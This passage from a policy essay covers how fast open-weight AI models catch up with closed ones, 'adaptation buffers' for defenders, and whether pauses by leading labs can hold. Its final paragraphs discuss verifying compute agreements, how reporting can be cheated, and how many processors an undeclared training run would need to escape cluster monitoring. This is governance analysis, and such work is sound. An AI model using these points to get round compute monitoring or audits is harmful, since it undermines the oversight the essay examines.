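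Governments could instead regulate the companies that run open-weight models for customers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Holding them takes the memory of about ten H200 processors, and running the model takes more. Few people own such equipment, but a dozen H200s rent for about $24 an hour at the price used to calculate R1's training costs. A small criminal group could afford that, so the regulation would depend on cloud companies verifying their customers' identities, as Pilz and colleagues propose.

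### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time between when an ability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. She argues that society should use this time to strengthen its defences, because trying to prevent the spread altogether would require ever more intrusive controls as training a model with a given ability gets cheaper.

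The measured lags suggest that defenders have roughly two to eight months to prepare after a closed model's release. They can have longer if the developer warns them while the model is still private. By Anthropic's figures, an internal model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on AECI. In early December the company's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, was still at 179.4, according to 机器之心. An early warning about the internal model would have added at least two months.

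A recent case shows how the buffer might work. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. In the first half of 2027, both plan to switch to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. The week's cryptography news prompted Raschka to measure how far behind open-weight models are.

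If open-weight models reached the same ability within three months, many organisations would still be using the old algorithms, while eight months would leave time to replace many more of them. The announcement may shorten the interval, because other developers now know that such weaknesses exist and that a model can find them. In Cottier's study, that kind of knowledge sped up GPT-3's spread more than anything else. But the companies could hardly have kept the request secret when the whole internet had to change its cryptography.

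A few months is enough time to install a prepared software update, but not to create a new agency or pass most laws. Pilz and colleagues add that some abilities may favour attackers so strongly that even a better model can't provide a defence. They worry most about biology, and suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, which would help no matter which model an attacker used. Measures like these take longer to put in place than the current lag, so governments would have to begin before a dangerous ability appears.

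### Whether a pause can hold

Many people argue that leading laboratories can't usefully pause because others would catch up. Pilz and colleagues support part of this claim, since they expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability, and an extended pause to become less effective as more groups gain it.

The distinction that tilmanr and Schaeffer draw between homegrown and US-derived progress counts against the claim, because followers who depend on the leaders would slow down too. A simple calculation shows how much the mix matters. Measure progress in months of normal advance at the frontier, and suppose a follower stays $G$ months behind while moving at the leader's speed of 1. Let $h$ be the speed it could manage alone, and let the rest of its speed be proportional to the gap, since there is less to borrow as the gap shrinks. If the leader stops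 completely, the follower catches up after

$$t = \frac{G}{1-h}\,\ln\frac{1}{h}\ \text{months}.$$

If the pause also cuts off all borrowing, the time is $G/h$. The table uses a gap of six months.

| Share of follower's speed that is its own | Gap closed in a six-week pause | Time to catch up fully | Time if borrowing also stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 months | 6.3 months | 6.7 months |
| 50% | 1.3 months | 8.3 months | 12 months |
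| 20% | 1.3 months | 12.1 months | 30 months |

Dependence hardly matters in a short pause, because the follower still has almost as much to borrow as before, but it matters a great deal in a long one, particularly if the leaders also protect their models. That is a good reason to work on distillation before any long pause. Nobody has measured $h$, and the real process is surely less regular than the formula.

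The calculation also undermines the claim that every pause fails. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Even a complete stop for six weeks would use up less than a quarter of a six-month lead, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research.

If a laboratory pauses alone, another closed laboratory could overtake it long before an open-weight developer catches up. On AECI, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 174.6 and Fable 5.2 at 179.4, and Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable settings. For pauses of a few weeks or months, agreement among the leading laboratories is therefore more urgent than controlling the developers behind them.

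The leaders would need a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing and publish how much goes to capabilities research. In their example, a slowdown reduces that share from 66 to 20 percent. They consider basic reporting too easy to cheat, but think that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. Unlike compute thresholds, the scheme would work even if individual training runs stayed small. But it would cover only companies whose data centres the auditors know about.

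Undeclared projects are a harder problem for an international agreement. One proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. backslashN fears that Anthropic's disclosure makes this unsafe, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models. At the speed DeepSeek achieved in pretraining, a three-month run of $10^{25}$ operations would take about 3,700 of its processors, which would be much easier to hide than the 37,000 or so needed for $10^{26}$.

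Vladimir_Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much computing the worrying abilities need, and guesses that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 would still take about $10^{26}$ operations with the newest methods. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the 37,000 processors needed for this. But if efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, the same model would need fewer than 6,000 processors after two years.
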